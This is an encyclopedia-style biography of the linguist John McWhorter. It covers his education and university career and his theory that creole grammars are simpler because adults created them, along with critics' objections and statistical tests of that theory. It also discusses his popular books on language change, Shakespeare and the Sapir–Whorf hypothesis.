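# John McWhorter: linguist, author and New York Times columnist

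## Education and university posts

John McWhorter (born in Philadelphia in 1965) is an American linguist who teaches at Columbia University in New York. He studies creole languages and, more broadly, what happens to a grammar when many adults have to learn it. He is better known for his books on language for general readers, the podcast *Lexicon Valley*, *Losing the Race* (2000), which made him a commentator on race, and the opinion column he has written for The New York Times since 2021. He has spent most, but not all, of his working life in universities.

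### From French to linguistics

McWhorter has no high school diploma. In a 2003 C-SPAN interview about his book *Authentically Black*, he recalled leaving school after tenth grade for Simon's Rock, a college that takes students early. He earned a two-year associate's degree there, then completed a bachelor's degree in French at Rutgers in two more years, graduating in 1985. He chose French because he was already good at it, and later regretted not pushing himself to study history or a science. An adviser at Rutgers made him take many other languages, and by the end he had realized that he liked languages much more than French literature.

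Simon's Rock, his first college, places the turning point earlier. According to its *John McWhorter ’81*, a Latin teacher there, Pat Ackerman, suggested to him that language was his calling, and he has said of the college, "I became a linguist here." Both accounts can be true, since he did not act on the idea for some years. He went first to New York University for a master's degree in American studies, partly because he wanted to live in New York and partly to study the history of American popular entertainment. He considered continuing in that field but decided he would not have been very good at it. After three years in the city he moved to Stanford, where he spent five years and received his doctorate in linguistics in 1993.

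### Pidgins, creoles and the Saramaccan dissertation

A pidgin is a reduced, makeshift language that groups use when they have no language in common, and it is nobody's mother tongue. A creole is a full native language that arose from contact between peoples, often under slavery. Linguists still dispute how creoles arise, including whether they all began as pidgins. Despite its name, Hawaiian Pidgin is a creole, as McWhorter pointed out in *John McWhorter on Linguistics, Music, and Race* (2020), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. From the 1890s on, it developed among laborers whom planters brought to Hawaii from many countries to harvest pineapples.

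McWhorter wrote his dissertation on Saramaccan, a creole with roughly 58,000 speakers in Suriname, in northern South America. In the 1660s Suriname was an English plantation colony, and the Africans enslaved there mostly spoke Fongbe and Kikongo. The Dutch then took over the colony, and Portuguese-speaking Jewish slave owners arrived from Brazil, probably bringing slaves with them. Some of the enslaved people escaped into the rainforest and stayed free, and their descendants speak Saramaccan. It mixes material from all of these groups' languages and also has features that come from none of them. It is also tonal, so changing the pitch of a syllable can produce a different word.

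In his dissertation, McWhorter examined how such a language comes into being. He published it in 1997, with few changes, as *Towards a New Model of Creole Genesis*. Winford (2000) reviewed the book in *John H. McWhorter, Towards a new model of creole genesis*. Creolists had by then proposed several processes to explain where creole grammar comes from. McWhorter wanted a single account that could include a number of them, and he tried it out on two parts of Saramaccan grammar.

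One was the serial verb construction, which has two or more verbs in one clause with no "and" or "to" between them, roughly like saying "he take knife cut bread" for "he cut the bread with a knife." The other was the copula, the word or words equivalent to English "be."

Serial verbs bear on the question of where creole grammar comes from. The linguist Derek Bickerton held that creoles draw on a program for grammar inborn in all humans, and serial verbs were part of his evidence. If he was right, it should matter little which languages the enslaved people had spoken before. The rival explanation is that they carried serial verbs over from those languages, such as Fongbe, which has them. Spencer (2012), in a student thesis on Sranan, another creole of Suriname, observed that linguists have used the same constructions as evidence for both positions, and cited a 1992 work by McWhorter as an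 example of the argument for African origins.

Winford found the book informative and "quite stimulating" but somewhat dated, because four years had passed since the dissertation and McWhorter had left out much recent work on the origin of creoles. McWhorter had described himself in the preface as one of a third generation of creolists, unafraid to challenge the field's conventional wisdom. He later did so with the theory that creole grammars are simpler than most because adults created them.

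### Cornell and Berkeley

McWhorter's first teaching job was as an assistant professor of linguistics at Cornell, usually dated 1993 to 1995. He told C-SPAN, however, that he first held a postdoctoral position at the University of California, Berkeley, then taught at Cornell for one year before going back to Berkeley, where people already knew him. *The Essentials*, a 2017 profile in Columbia College Today, dates the start of his Berkeley professorship to 1995, so the Cornell year was probably 1994–95. He said he left so soon because of some events in the department, which he did not describe, and the lack of sun in Ithaca. In November 2026 he returned to Cornell to give a public lecture that drew on his memories of teaching there, and also visited a linguistics class, according to *At Cornell, McWhorter argues America's progress outweighs failures* (2026), an article on a local news site.

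Berkeley at first appointed him jointly in linguistics and African-American studies. He came to think this was a mistake and withdrew from the second department after a few years. He told C-SPAN that this happened before he was publicly known as a commentator on race. Alongside linguistics, he taught courses on the history of black musical theater, for which his New York master's degree was useful. He earned tenure and supervised research in his own specialty until he left. He chaired the committee for *Substrate Transfer in Saramaccan Creole* (Kramer 2002), a Berkeley dissertation on a language he had studied himself.

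### The think tank

A second career that he says he never planned drew him away. In late 1996 the school board of Oakland, next door to Berkeley, announced that it would teach black pupils partly in Black English, a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. Reporters wanted a black linguist to comment, and McWhorter worked the closest. A dispute over affirmative action at Berkeley followed, then an essay, and then *Losing the Race*, after which editors and producers kept calling him.

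McWhorter went to work for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York and one of the organizations he had written and spoken for. He told an interviewer in Columbia News' *Living Language* that he left academic life in 2002, but Columbia College Today has him at Berkeley until 2003. A C-SPAN interview broadcast in March 2003 largely explains the difference. He was then on leave from Berkeley for the year and writing full time in New York as a senior fellow of the institute, so he had stopped teaching in 2002 but still held his Berkeley post in 2003. He also told C-SPAN that he would be staying at Berkeley, so he evidently planned only a year away, but he later resigned.

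McWhorter's stated reasons for giving up tenure were practical. In 2003 he said that the institute was good at getting its fellows into the media, and that he was working on a book about the growing informality of American English that needed more research than he could do while teaching. A few years later, in a New York Sun column titled *I Love My Think Tank*, he wrote that he had thought he could do his work as a race commentator better by doing it full time in New York, while continuing linguistics on the side.

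He wrote that column because some people took him for a black front man whom white donors paid to say what they wanted to hear. The New York Times had just illustrated an article with his photograph. By his summary, the article argued that conservative think tanks tell their writers to promote the companies that fund them, and it faulted him for saying on the radio that Wal-Mart provides jobs for poor black people. McWhorter replied that he had not known Wal-Mart was a donor, that nobody had ever shown him a list of donors, and that the institute was his employer just as Berkeley had been: "They sign my paycheck."

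That is a fair answer to the charge that he took instructions, if one believes him, and he had already published the views in question while still employed at Berkeley. It is a weaker answer to the milder suspicion that a free-market institute hires people who already agree with its donors. He came close to admitting this himself when he wrote that someone employed by a free-market think tank would naturally not see Wal-Mart as a scourge. He still has ties to the institute. Manhattan Institute's *John H. McWhorter* lists him as a contributing editor of its magazine, *City Journal*.

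### Columbia, a university without a linguistics department

McWhorter returned to teaching in 2008, when Columbia hired him as an adjunct to teach Contemporary Civilization, an undergraduate Core Curriculum course outside his field. He has said he was reading much of the material for the first time. He took the spring of 2010 off and was not sure he would return. Then Alan Timberlake, a professor of Slavic languages, asked him to stay and teach "Introduction to Linguistics," and he agreed. By September 2011, Columbia's student blog had included the course in a list of classes to take before graduating.

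Columbia had closed its linguistics department, so McWhorter had none to join. Spier (2023) describes the closure in *He Cut That Cake With a Knife*, an article for a student magazine. The department was small, and its best-known member, William Diver, had built a theory of language directly opposed to Noam Chomsky's, which dominated American linguistics at the time. When the department refused tenure to a younger colleague, Erica García, the administration saw that it was hiring nobody, drawing too few students and out of step with the rest of the field, and suspended it in 1981.

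Other accounts date the closure to 1989. Spier's own evidence suggests that a suspension in 1981 and a final decision around 1989 could explain both dates. Diver was still protesting in 1989 against the idea of eliminating the department, and two months later the university's Executive Committee conceded that it had consulted no outside linguists. Harvard Magazine's *Linguistics* (1994) attributes the closure to budget cuts and mentions that Yale's department also closed. This is compatible with isolation as a cause, because a university that is short of money looks first at departments with few students and few allies.

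Columbia gave McWhorter a regular post as an associate professor in the Department of English and Comparative Literature, a placement he called an "administrative convenience." The appointment dates to the fall of 2012, since Columbia News placed it "last fall" in an interview that Edge's *LIVING LANGUAGE* (2013) reproduced on February 20, 2013. He had given up the same rank at Berkeley about ten years earlier. He told Columbia News that he had left academic life easily but then came to miss it, that he felt more at home among scholars than among political writers, and that he was glad to have a university library close by.

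His title has changed since. Columbia revived its undergraduate major in linguistics in 2021, and *Welcome to CLAUSE*, the Columbia Linguistics Program's news blog, places the program in the Department of Slavic Languages, which was Timberlake's department. *Linguistics*, Columbia's current course bulletin, lists McWhorter as Associate Professor of Linguistics, while *John H. McWhorter*, on the university's American studies site, lists him as an associate professor in the Slavic Department. Another Columbia page, also headed *John H. McWhorter*, still gives the old English title.

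The program is small, but its introductory course is large. The bulletin lists two people as the program's own faculty, McWhorter and the senior lecturer Meredith Landman, along with about thirty affiliates from other departments. In 2023, Spier put the introductory course's enrollment at nearly 300 students a year. McWhorter was teaching it again in the fall of 2026, with 156 students enrolled and room for 300.

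### Two kinds of writing

In the Columbia News interview, McWhorter compared writing for newspapers and magazines to eating "candy or hot dogs," a pleasure that does not last. He said academic writing is "more like Scotch or brussels sprouts" because it is permanent, and that it is the work he wakes up thinking about. He also said that the two kinds of work take different brains, that his media career was a complete accident, and that he would never do academic work on race. He writes about language for both scholars and the public, but he writes about race only for the public and does not present that writing as research.

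McWhorter had made a similar complaint about magazines ten years earlier, when he was working for the think tank. He told C-SPAN that people read an article and throw the issue away, and that he had collected his essays in *Authentically Black* partly to make them last. He had also kept up his linguistics through those years, when it was no longer what paid him. One could discount some of what he told his university's news office, since he had just received a permanent post and had every reason to put scholarship first, but he had no such reason at the think tank.

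In 2017 McWhorter told Columbia College Today that journalism was still pleasurable but soon forgotten, and that books were still around forever, but "we're moving away from a book age." He had come to find podcasting more satisfying than writing for the press because it reached intelligent people faster and more directly. He had no new book planned and meant to spend his coming sabbatical teaching himself Mandarin.

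## Creole languages and why some grammars are simpler

McWhorter's central claim as a linguist is that some grammars are simpler than others, and that the simpler ones have usually gone through a period when many adults had to learn them. This contradicts the common teaching that all languages are equally complex, and that a language with few endings is more complex elsewhere. McWhorter objects that nobody has explained what would keep total complexity equal, according to *Book review* (Winkler, 2005), a long review of his collection *Defining Creole*.

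### How a grammar fills up and empties

A language passed from parents to children accumulates features it doesn't need. McWhorter described to Publishers Weekly (2011) how a plural ending might arise. Speakers begin using a word like "bunch" for more than one of anything, and it shrinks to a single sound on the end of the noun. Thousands of such changes produce "needless complication," which persists because children learn all of it, including the irregular parts.

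Adults simplify a language's grammar because they are bad at learning it. In a 2015 blog post, *John McWhorter responds*, McWhorter wrote that this changes a language permanently only when adult learners are so numerous that children grow up hearing the learners' version and take it as the norm. Contact alone mostly just mixes languages. The sociolinguist Peter Trudgill puts the necessary share of adult learners at about half. The change is also more likely if no schools or media preserve the older form.

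In the abstract of a lecture, *What Adults do to Language and How They Create New Ones*, McWhorter says that adults have outnumbered children among the learners of certain languages only since farming began, about 10,000 years ago. He concludes that languages are naturally about as complex as the Slavic languages or many Native American ones, and that English and Indonesian belong to a fairly new type. Creoles are the extreme case, because adults learned so little of a language that they produced a pidgin, which later speakers turned into a full language.

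### English and the Vikings

The English verb is the same in "I walk," "you walk" and "we walk." Only "he walks" has an inflection, a change in a word's form that marks grammar. Spanish has a different form for each person: *camino, caminas, camina, caminamos, camináis, caminan*. Old English was closer to Spanish, with four present-tense forms for a verb like "love."

McWhorter traces the change to the Scandinavian Vikings who settled in England from the ninth century on and learned English as adults. Most people could not read, and there was hardly any schooling to correct them. After the Norman Conquest, the educated wrote in French for a long time. When they returned to English, the old literary standard was barely remembered, and they wrote the language as people spoke it. He does not attribute the change to the French, who were too few and soon switched to English.

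McWhorter argues that English lost more than endings. He compares it with word-for-word German, which has "my father alone come is" for "my father has come alone" and "himself better feels" for "is feeling better." In his view, English dropped more of the grammar it inherited from Proto-Germanic, the ancestor of both languages, than any of its relatives did.

A commenter under the post pointed out that Yiddish and some other modern Germanic languages also don't put verbs at the end of the clause as German does, which weakens the comparison. The dates are also a problem, because the King James Bible of 1611 still has "is come," "thou walkest" and "he walketh," centuries after the Vikings' descendants had become English speakers. The loss of grammatical gender and most noun cases is better evidence for the theory, because it happened much earlier and began in the north, where many Scandinavians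 had settled.

The same commenter found it strange that speakers of Old Norse would have simplified a language so close to their own. The closeness may have made it easy. If words had similar stems but different endings, people could drop the endings and still understand each other.

Sarah Thomason, a specialist in language contact whose work McWhorter says he treats as a Bible, raised a broader objection. In a comment that the blog Languagehat reproduced in *Simplification Isn't Simple*, she wrote that great numbers of non-native speakers have learned Russian over the centuries without simplifying its word forms. People in the Pacific Northwest regularly learned their neighbors' languages before European settlement, yet those languages have some of the most complex word structure in the world. McWhorter replied that Russian spread largely through schools, print and later the media, so learners'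 versions never became the standard. That explains the Russian case but not the Pacific Northwest, which had no schools or print. He would have to say that adult learners there never made up close to half of a language's speakers, which may be true but is hard to check.

Wider evidence supports a link between adult learning and simpler grammar but doesn't settle how it works. *Adaptive Communication* (2015), a statistical comparison of many languages, found that languages that have had many adult learners tend to have fewer distinct word forms. Atkinson, Smith and Kirby (2018) tested possible mechanisms in experiments. Learners' simplifications did not spread under any of the conditions they first tried, which cast doubt on the idea that adult mistakes simply accumulate. In a further experiment, however, people communicating with each other preferred to adopt simplifications like those non-native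 learners make. Adult learners may therefore change a language mostly through the way others talk with them.

McWhorter made the full case in *Language Interrupted* (2007), which he has described as "read by essentially no one." It covers English, Persian and several other languages. Persian lost much of its inflection between its Old and Middle periods, during a gap in the written record. McWhorter traces the loss to the ethnically mixed Achaemenid Empire, and treats the simplified grammar as evidence that many immigrants had arrived. Commenters at Languagehat called this hand-waving, and the argument does risk being circular, because it infers the immigration from the grammar that the immigration is supposed to explain. The Viking case is stronger because historians know about the Vikings from other evidence.

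### The creole prototype

In a 1998 article in the journal *Language*, McWhorter proposed that a linguist could recognize a creole from its grammar alone, without knowing its history. A creole combines three traits:

1. It has little or no inflection.
2. It makes little or no use of tone to distinguish words or mark grammar.
3. Its word-building is regular, so a prefix or suffix adds the same meaning wherever it appears.

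English fails on word-building because "re-" means "again" in "rewrite" but not in "remark." Word-building is more predictable in Saramaccan, the subject of McWhorter's dissertation. *Part IV*, a course page from NTU in Singapore, gives his example of doubling, which turns *lái*, "to load," into *láilái*, "loaded." Saramaccan also has some less predictable formations, such as *sísíbi*, "broom," from *síbi*, "to sweep."

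McWhorter attributes the simplicity of creole grammars to how young the languages are. People using a pidgin can communicate without inflectional endings, tones or opaque prefixes, so a pidgin lacks them, and a creole has not existed long enough to develop them again. He therefore also predicted that no older language would lack all three. Many lack one or two; Mandarin, for example, has very little inflection but uses tone extensively.

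McWhorter allowed for creoles that fit his hypothesis imperfectly, and Winkler lists several of them. Sango, in central Africa, has a few inflections and uses tone for grammar. Berbice Dutch Creole kept endings from the African language Ijo, which its creators went on speaking for a long time. Louisiana Creole has been spoken alongside Cajun French since plantation days. Each explanation is plausible, but the more of them the hypothesis relies on, the harder it is to refute.

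The linguist Salikoko Mufwene rejects the whole approach for a related reason. He argues that all members of a proper language type must share its defining features, whereas McWhorter finds his three in only some creoles. McWhorter maintained his hypothesis in *The Creole Debate* (2018), writing that "in twenty years I have encountered not a single counterexample," as quoted by Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

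Tone is the weakest of the three traits. The creole Saramaccan is tonal, though McWhorter's original wording allows for this because it concerned tone that distinguishes words of one syllable or marks grammar. He refined his definitions in *Tying up loose ends* (2011). In *Creole Prosodic Systems Are Areal, Not Simple*, Yakpo (2021) argues instead that a creole's tone depends on neighboring languages rather than on its age. Creoles and colonial varieties of European languages tend to have tone on the African side of the Atlantic and stress on the American side, with mixed systems in the Caribbean.

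The hardest test of McWhorter's creole prototype comes from languages that are not creoles. Keo, Ngadha and some other languages of central Flores, an island in eastern Indonesia, have practically no prefixes or suffixes, though most other Austronesian languages have them, and they lack tones like Mandarin's. They therefore closely resemble the older languages that, according to the prototype, should not exist. McWhorter answers that ordinary change does not remove nearly all of a language's prefixes and suffixes, and that large numbers of adults must once have learned these languages too.

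Linguists have described Keo's lack of affixes, but McWhorter infers the adult learners from his own theory. Nobody left a record of those adults, so any account of who they were and when they arrived is speculation. As with Persian, the grammar is the main evidence for the event that is meant to explain it. Anyone who does not already accept the theory could reasonably take Keo as the missing counterexample.

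### Measuring simplicity

McWhorter's prototype lists certain features that creoles lack. In *The World's Simplest Grammars Are Creole Grammars* (2001), he went further and argued that creole grammars are simpler overall. He proposed four tests for comparing whole grammars. Under these tests, a grammar is more complex if it has more "marked" sounds (roughly, sounds that are unusual among the world's languages), if its syntax needs more rules, if it forces speakers to express finer distinctions of meaning, and, in most cases, if it has inflection.

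His example of a forced distinction comes from Kikongo, one of the African languages that contributed to Saramaccan. An English speaker who says "I bought a goat" only has to put the event in the past. A Kikongo speaker also has to choose a form that shows how long ago it was. Saramaccan, his main example of a simple grammar, has few marked sounds, no inflection and no noun classes.

McWhorter concluded that if one could rank all languages from simplest to most complex, the ranking would begin with a group made up entirely of creoles. Other creoles could still be more complex than some older languages, and the conclusion does not concern what creoles can express. In his view, older languages have "ornamental" extras that communication does not need, and creoles have had less time to accumulate them.

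In *Simple and transparent*, one of the replies the journal printed, Seuren (2001) agreed with the thesis but complained that he and Herman Wekker had published most of it in 1986. He compared creole speakers to a family on a camping trip, which manages with a few knives and forks after leaving a drawer of special cutlery at home. He also wanted better evidence, and suggested that linguists list every question a grammar obliges its speakers to answer before they can form a sentence, as with the Kikongo past, and then count the questions for many creoles and non-creoles. Until somebody did so, he thought, the theory would remain "putative or impressionistic."

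Jacques Arends, replying in the same issue, noted that the *Guinness Book of World Records* had already named Saramaccan the world's least complex language in 1971. He objected that McWhorter's tests only count sounds, tones and distinctions and ignore how complicated each rule is, though some creoles have intricate rules for running words together. Lefebvre (2001) likewise argued in *What you see is not always what you get* that creoles have hidden complexity. Mufwene, reviewing a book of responses in *Simplicity and Complexity in Creoles and Pidgins*, doubted that linguists yet had a measure that did not favor one kind of language over another.

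This is a serious problem for the 2001 claim. If a count includes endings, which are easy to see, but omits rules of interpretation, which are harder to find, a language with few endings will almost automatically look simple. McWhorter replies that the English case doesn't need a general definition of complexity, because English can be compared directly with its relatives. He also separates the 2001 claim from the creole prototype, as he does in *The Creole Debate*, so that the prototype can hold even if linguists never agree on how to rank whole grammars.

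### The missing Spanish creoles

Both claims depend on creoles having begun as pidgins. In *The Missing Spanish Creoles* (2000), McWhorter asked where that happened. The usual answer was on plantations, where a few Europeans enslaved many Africans. The Africans heard too little of the European language to learn it and made a creole out of what they had picked up.

If that were enough, he argued, Spanish America should be full of creoles. Colonies such as Mexico had similar proportions of slaves to Europeans, and slaves had as little contact with native speakers. Yet almost no Spanish creoles exist. He rejected the idea that the Spanish were kinder, arguing that they were just as brutal whatever the law required. He also rejected the idea that Spanish creoles had once existed and died out, because it didn't explain why they died out only there.

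His own explanation is that Spain, unlike other powers, had no slave-trading posts on the African coast. Africans who worked around the English posts developed a pidgin English, which captives carried across the ocean. Newcomers and children on the plantations could then learn the pidgin instead of English. Spanish colonies had no such pidgin, so adults learned Spanish imperfectly, and their children learned it well.

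McWhorter used a standard method for showing that languages are related to argue that the English creoles around the Atlantic descend from one West African pidgin. These creoles share six grammatical features that he could not trace to English or to African languages, and speakers in so many places are unlikely to have invented the same oddities independently. Winkler found this "fairly convincing."

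She was less satisfied with the account of the children. If slaves' children in Mexico could learn Spanish, why did slaves' children elsewhere not learn English? McWhorter points to Hawaii, where children created a creole from the pidgin around them although their schools taught standard English. The example supports him on the children, but it also weakens his case, because the Hawaiian pidgin developed among plantation laborers, so a plantation can evidently produce a pidgin without an African trading post.

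Mufwene proposes a rival history that doesn't require a pidgin. In his account, before the big plantations, Africans lived on small homesteads alongside Europeans and learned fairly good versions of the Europeans' languages. Later arrivals learned from those Africans, and the language moved further from its source with each wave. McWhorter answered with early written samples of slaves' speech from Suriname and Martinique. According to Winkler, he argues that some features of these samples make sense only if the homestead slaves had at some point learned a pidgin.

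### Creole exceptionalism

Michel DeGraff, a linguist at MIT and a native speaker of Haitian Creole, objects to the idea that creoles are a special kind of language, which he calls "creole exceptionalism." In his view, the idea continues the thinking of colonial writers who considered slaves' languages primitive, and it still does harm, for example by helping to keep Haitian Creole out of schools. He also thinks it is linguistically wrong. Adults have learned new languages throughout history, and he thinks creoles developed through the same processes that turned Latin into French.

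Winkler reports that McWhorter considers DeGraff's account of creole syntax partly compatible with his own but incomplete. One of his examples is ergativity, in which a language marks the subject of "she saw him" differently from the subject of "she slept." Marathi, a language of India, is ergative, but the Portuguese creole that arose among Marathi speakers in Korlai is not. McWhorter attributes the loss to a pidgin stage, since no pidgin he knows of is ergative. Portuguese is not ergative either, though, so the creole could have followed Portuguese instead.

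In *The Creole Debate* he argued that the present structure of creoles "reveals their origins in robust simplification of source language structures." Part of his evidence is that creoles often drop the verb "to be" and use an infinitive for every person. Haitian has *manje*, "eat," where French has *je mange* and *nous mangeons*. But that example is ambiguous too, because the French infinitive *manger*, the participle *mangé* and the polite form *mangez* all sound the same. Learners would have heard that form constantly and might have settled on it without first speaking a pidgin.

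He also replied to his critics that if creoles have no distinctive structure, linguists can learn no more about how languages change from creoles than from any other languages. He doubts that many creolists would be happy to say so. Neither this argument nor the colonial history that DeGraff describes settles whether creoles differ from other languages, but that can be tested on a large sample.

### The statistical tests

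Parkvall (2008) made an early attempt to measure whether creoles are simpler. According to NTU, he compared 29 pidgins and creoles with 153 other languages on 53 features that reflect complexity, taken from a world atlas of languages. The pidgins and creoles scored as less complex, though he added that this has no bearing on what they can express.

Bakker, Daval-Markussen and colleagues then combined several sets of data in *Creoles are typologically distinct from non-creoles* (2011, reprinted 2013). One set covered 122 features of English and 33 English-based varieties, mostly creoles. Another came from a comparison of 18 creole grammars, and a third was Parkvall's. They used regression and a technique from biology that draws family trees and networks from shared traits. Creoles grouped together, apart from other languages, and the team called the evidence "robust."

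The results depend heavily on which features the data sets include. Creolists designed two of those data sets to describe creoles, so they contain many features that creoles were already known to have. Kouwenberg and Singler (2020), in *Are creoles a special type of language?*, complained that the methods had gone almost unchallenged because many creolists do not understand them. Bakker (2011), in a mailing-list message titled *word order typology in "Nature"*, complained that the distinctness of creoles was controversial only among creolists, when he thought it was obvious to people who compare languages worldwide.

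In the best-known test, run in 2017, Damián Blasi, Susanne Maria Michaelis and Martin Haspelmath showed that creoles have a recognizable profile. They compared 48 creoles with 111 other languages from around the world on 41 features, mostly word order and the structure of phrases and clauses. A computer program trained to pick out the creoles found 92% of them, and 96% of the languages it labeled as creoles were creoles. When the team shuffled the labels at random, the program found practically nothing.

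The three authors explain that profile by ancestry. Most creoles in the sample descend from both western European languages and West African or Pacific languages. Creoles with a Germanic parent usually put the possessor before the thing possessed, as in "the man's house," while those with a Romance parent usually put it after. The program's mistakes also fit this explanation. It classified English and Yoruba as creoles but failed to identify Angolar and Tayo, two creoles that are unlike most of the parent languages. No feature was the same in all creoles and different in all their ancestors. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's announcement, *Humans Learn Complex Grammatical Patterns Even in Extremely Challenging Circumstances*, Haspelmath concluded that "there is no evidence for a pidgin stage."

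That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The team acknowledged that its features covered word structure poorly, and two of McWhorter's three traits, inflection and word-building, concern word structure. Word order is also a poor test of simplification, because every language needs one and a learner gains little by dropping the one he hears. The study does show that creole speakers kept a great deal of their parent languages' grammar, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a pidgin with almost no grammar.

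More recent work supports a difference of degree. In *Measuring the similarity between languages* (2025), Lara Rüter and Ingo Plag applied several statistical methods to 21 features of word order and nouns, with similar results. In the abstract of an earlier talk on the project, *Assessing different quantitative approaches to measuring the similarity between languages*, they reported that creoles clearly differ from other languages, but only in particular combinations of features. They also found that the family-tree method, which Bakker's team had relied on, somewhat exaggerates how similar creoles are to each other.

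The argument over causes continues. In 2025 Mufwene and Enoch Aboh published a volume of papers on the view that creoles arose by the same processes as other languages. In a lecture abstract, *Neo-uniformitarianism and creole languages*, Bakker (2026) accepts that those processes are the same everywhere but argues that unusual events can still lead to unusual results. He counts colonial mass displacement and forced labor among such events, and objects to treating them like the ordinary passing of a language from parents to children.

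## Books and podcast on how language changes

McWhorter's creole theory concerns languages that large numbers of adults had to learn, but most of his books for general readers start from the fact that every language changes all the time, even when only children learn it. In several of them he defends kinds of speech that people look down on, and in one he attacks a belief about foreign languages that many people like.

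### Change without decay

*The Power of Babel* (2002) treats the world's languages, about 6,000 by McWhorter's count, as descendants of a single language spoken in eastern Africa some 150,000 years ago. Linguists cannot test that claim, because the evidence that languages are related fades after roughly 10,000 years. The rest of the book, which doesn't depend on the claim, explains how languages drift apart as each changes in its own way, and how the language of a small society without writing can develop a more elaborate grammar than that of an industrial country.

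He also argues that no real line separates a language from a dialect. Speakers of Swedish, Norwegian and Danish understand each other more easily than a speaker of standard Italian understands Milanese, but for political reasons the first three are called languages and Milanese is called a dialect.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, in the Los Angeles Times, found it entertaining and informative but was less keen than McWhorter on current changes in English. Kathryn Hughes complained in the New Statesman about the casual style and some factual errors. Newsweek's reviewer found mistakes in the examples from Latin, whose change into French McWhorter often uses as an illustration.

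*Words on the Move* (2016) applies the same view to present-day English. In *Slanguage*, a Hidden Brain radio interview about the book, McWhorter compared a dictionary definition to a photograph of someone at 39. When that person looks different ten years later, nobody concludes that something has gone wrong.

In McWhorter's account, "literally" first meant "by the letter." People used it to insist that a statement was exact, and a word used that way easily comes to mean just "really." They could then say "I was literally dying of thirst." The word can now mean its own opposite, as can "seed," which can mean putting seeds into a field or taking them out of a watermelon.

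The comparison works less well than he suggests. The object makes it obvious which "seed" someone means when they seed a field or a watermelon, but "he literally ran away" may leave a listener unsure whether he actually ran. The change makes "literally" slightly less clear, though English speakers have other ways to make their meaning plain.

McWhorter rejects the usual complaint that, since "like" means "similar to," people who use it constantly must be afraid to commit themselves. He describes this complaint in an essay that Hot Air's *The evolution of "like"* (2016) reprints in part. In an earlier piece, which The Rumpus' *Like, Considering the Other Side* (2014) summarizes, he argued that the "like" in "This is, like, the only way to make it work" softens news that the listener may not welcome.

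By 2021 he was stressing a nearly opposite use of "like." *McWhorter returns to the mundane* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) quotes his example of someone who finds a place full of children and then says, "There were, like, grandparents and cousins in there." Here "like" means roughly "you might not expect this, but." The post counters that "but also" would have worked as well, and that some young people say "like" far too often for every use to have a meaning.

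McWhorter seems to have since conceded part of this. Ong (2026), in *John McWhorter on the use of "like"*, summarizes a 2024 piece in which McWhorter treats "like" as a marker of casual talk that can also be filler. His individual examples of softening and stress are convincing, but he picked them, and only a count of ordinary conversation would show how many uses work this way. His account of the word's history is on firmer ground. In an episode of *Lexicon Valley* described in ArtsJournal's *So, Like, Where Did Everybody Saying 'Like' Come From?*, he and the sociolinguist Alexandra D'Arcy traced the usage back to at least the 1770s, long before the Beatniks or California teenagers who usually get blamed for it.

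McWhorter told Hidden Brain that schools should still teach standard English, because children need the socially acceptable forms, but that teachers should present them as fashion rather than logic. He compares saying "fewer books" instead of "less books" to his own switch to flat-fronted trousers after a girlfriend told him that pleats made him look old. He dislikes some usages himself, such as "Can I get a hamburger?", which he finds vulgar, though he admits he can't justify this.

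An earlier book, *Doing Our Own Thing* (2003), seems to contradict all this because its subtitle referred to the "degradation of language and music." McWhorter said the publisher thought the subtitle would sell, but that he should not have allowed it. He also said the book disappointed readers who expected a scolding about grammar.

### Adjusting Shakespeare

McWhorter thinks small changes in the meanings of words have added up until theater audiences can no longer follow Shakespeare. His favorite example is "generous." In *King Lear*, Edmund, an earl's illegitimate son, asks why people call him base when his mind is as "generous" as that of a child born in marriage. He means "noble," as McWhorter explained in PRI's *How Shakespeare came alive me and stays alive today* (2018). Anyone who takes the word in its modern sense thinks Edmund is boasting about how freely he gives, and misses his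 argument about birth.

McWhorter said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that about every tenth word in Shakespeare misleads modern listeners because its meaning has changed, especially in the late plays. "Wit," for instance, often meant knowledge. Familiar words cause more trouble than odd ones because listeners don't notice that the meaning is different. After about ten of these misunderstandings, he said, a person hearing the play for the first time is bored.

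McWhorter's longest argument for translating Shakespeare into modern English is an essay for American Theatre, taken from his early book *Word on the Street*. When Polonius sends his son off in *Hamlet*, he says, "And these few precepts in thy memory / Look thou character." "Character" here is a verb meaning "write." A few lines later Polonius warns that borrowing "dulls the edge of husbandry," where "husbandry" means thrift, not the care of farm animals. McWhorter wanted first-rate writers to do the translating, and pointed out that Russian and French audiences already hear Shakespeare in the language they speak.

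McWhorter later called for fewer changes to Shakespeare's language. In 2020 he praised Conrad Spoke, who replaces only the words that no longer make sense, so that "haggard" becomes "falcon." In a 2022 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said the plays need "not translations, but adjustments." The Oregon Shakespeare Festival had meanwhile commissioned modern English versions. PRI's presenter was appalled at first, but McWhorter persuaded him that some updating was a good idea.

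Antoni Cimolino, then general director of the Stratford Shakespeare Festival, objected in The New Republic's *Disputations* that Shakespeare's plays are dense poems in which one word can have several meanings. "Character" also suggests conduct, so Polonius may be telling his son what sort of man to become, in a play about a young man who has to find that out. A clearer word would keep only one of these meanings. Cimolino also doubted that anyone misunderstands Polonius's line when a competent actor speaks it.

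Bowman (2015), in *Entry from October 1, 2015*, objected more bluntly that McWhorter had called the old meaning of "generous" no longer available to us just after explaining it. This is a good point about readers, who can stop for a footnote. A theater audience can't, though McWhorter has allowed that theaters might reasonably expect people to read the play first.

Cimolino's objection is strong for "character" but weak for "generous," because "my mind as noble" keeps most of Edmund's meaning, including the play on birth, and fits the meter. Anyone arguing for adjustment therefore has to make the case word by word. Whether playgoers understand the language is a question of fact, and neither man offered the obvious evidence, which would come from asking them in the lobby what a speech had meant.

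### Language and thought

In *The Language Hoax* (2014), McWhorter argues against the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, the claim that the language people speak shapes how they think. It is named after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. In the 1930s Whorf wrote, incorrectly, that Hopi, a Native American language, had no words or grammar for time. *Does the World Look Different in Different Languages?* (Davis, 2016) reports that a later scholar who did fieldwork with the Hopi began a 677-page book on the subject with a Hopi sentence about a man waking a girl "quite early in the morning."

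McWhorter spends little time on Whorf. He argues against the popular belief that each language gives its speakers their own worldview. Journalists revived that belief when psychologists began to find real but limited effects of language on thought. McWhorter admires those experiments and accepts their results, but he denies that they show anything important about how people live.

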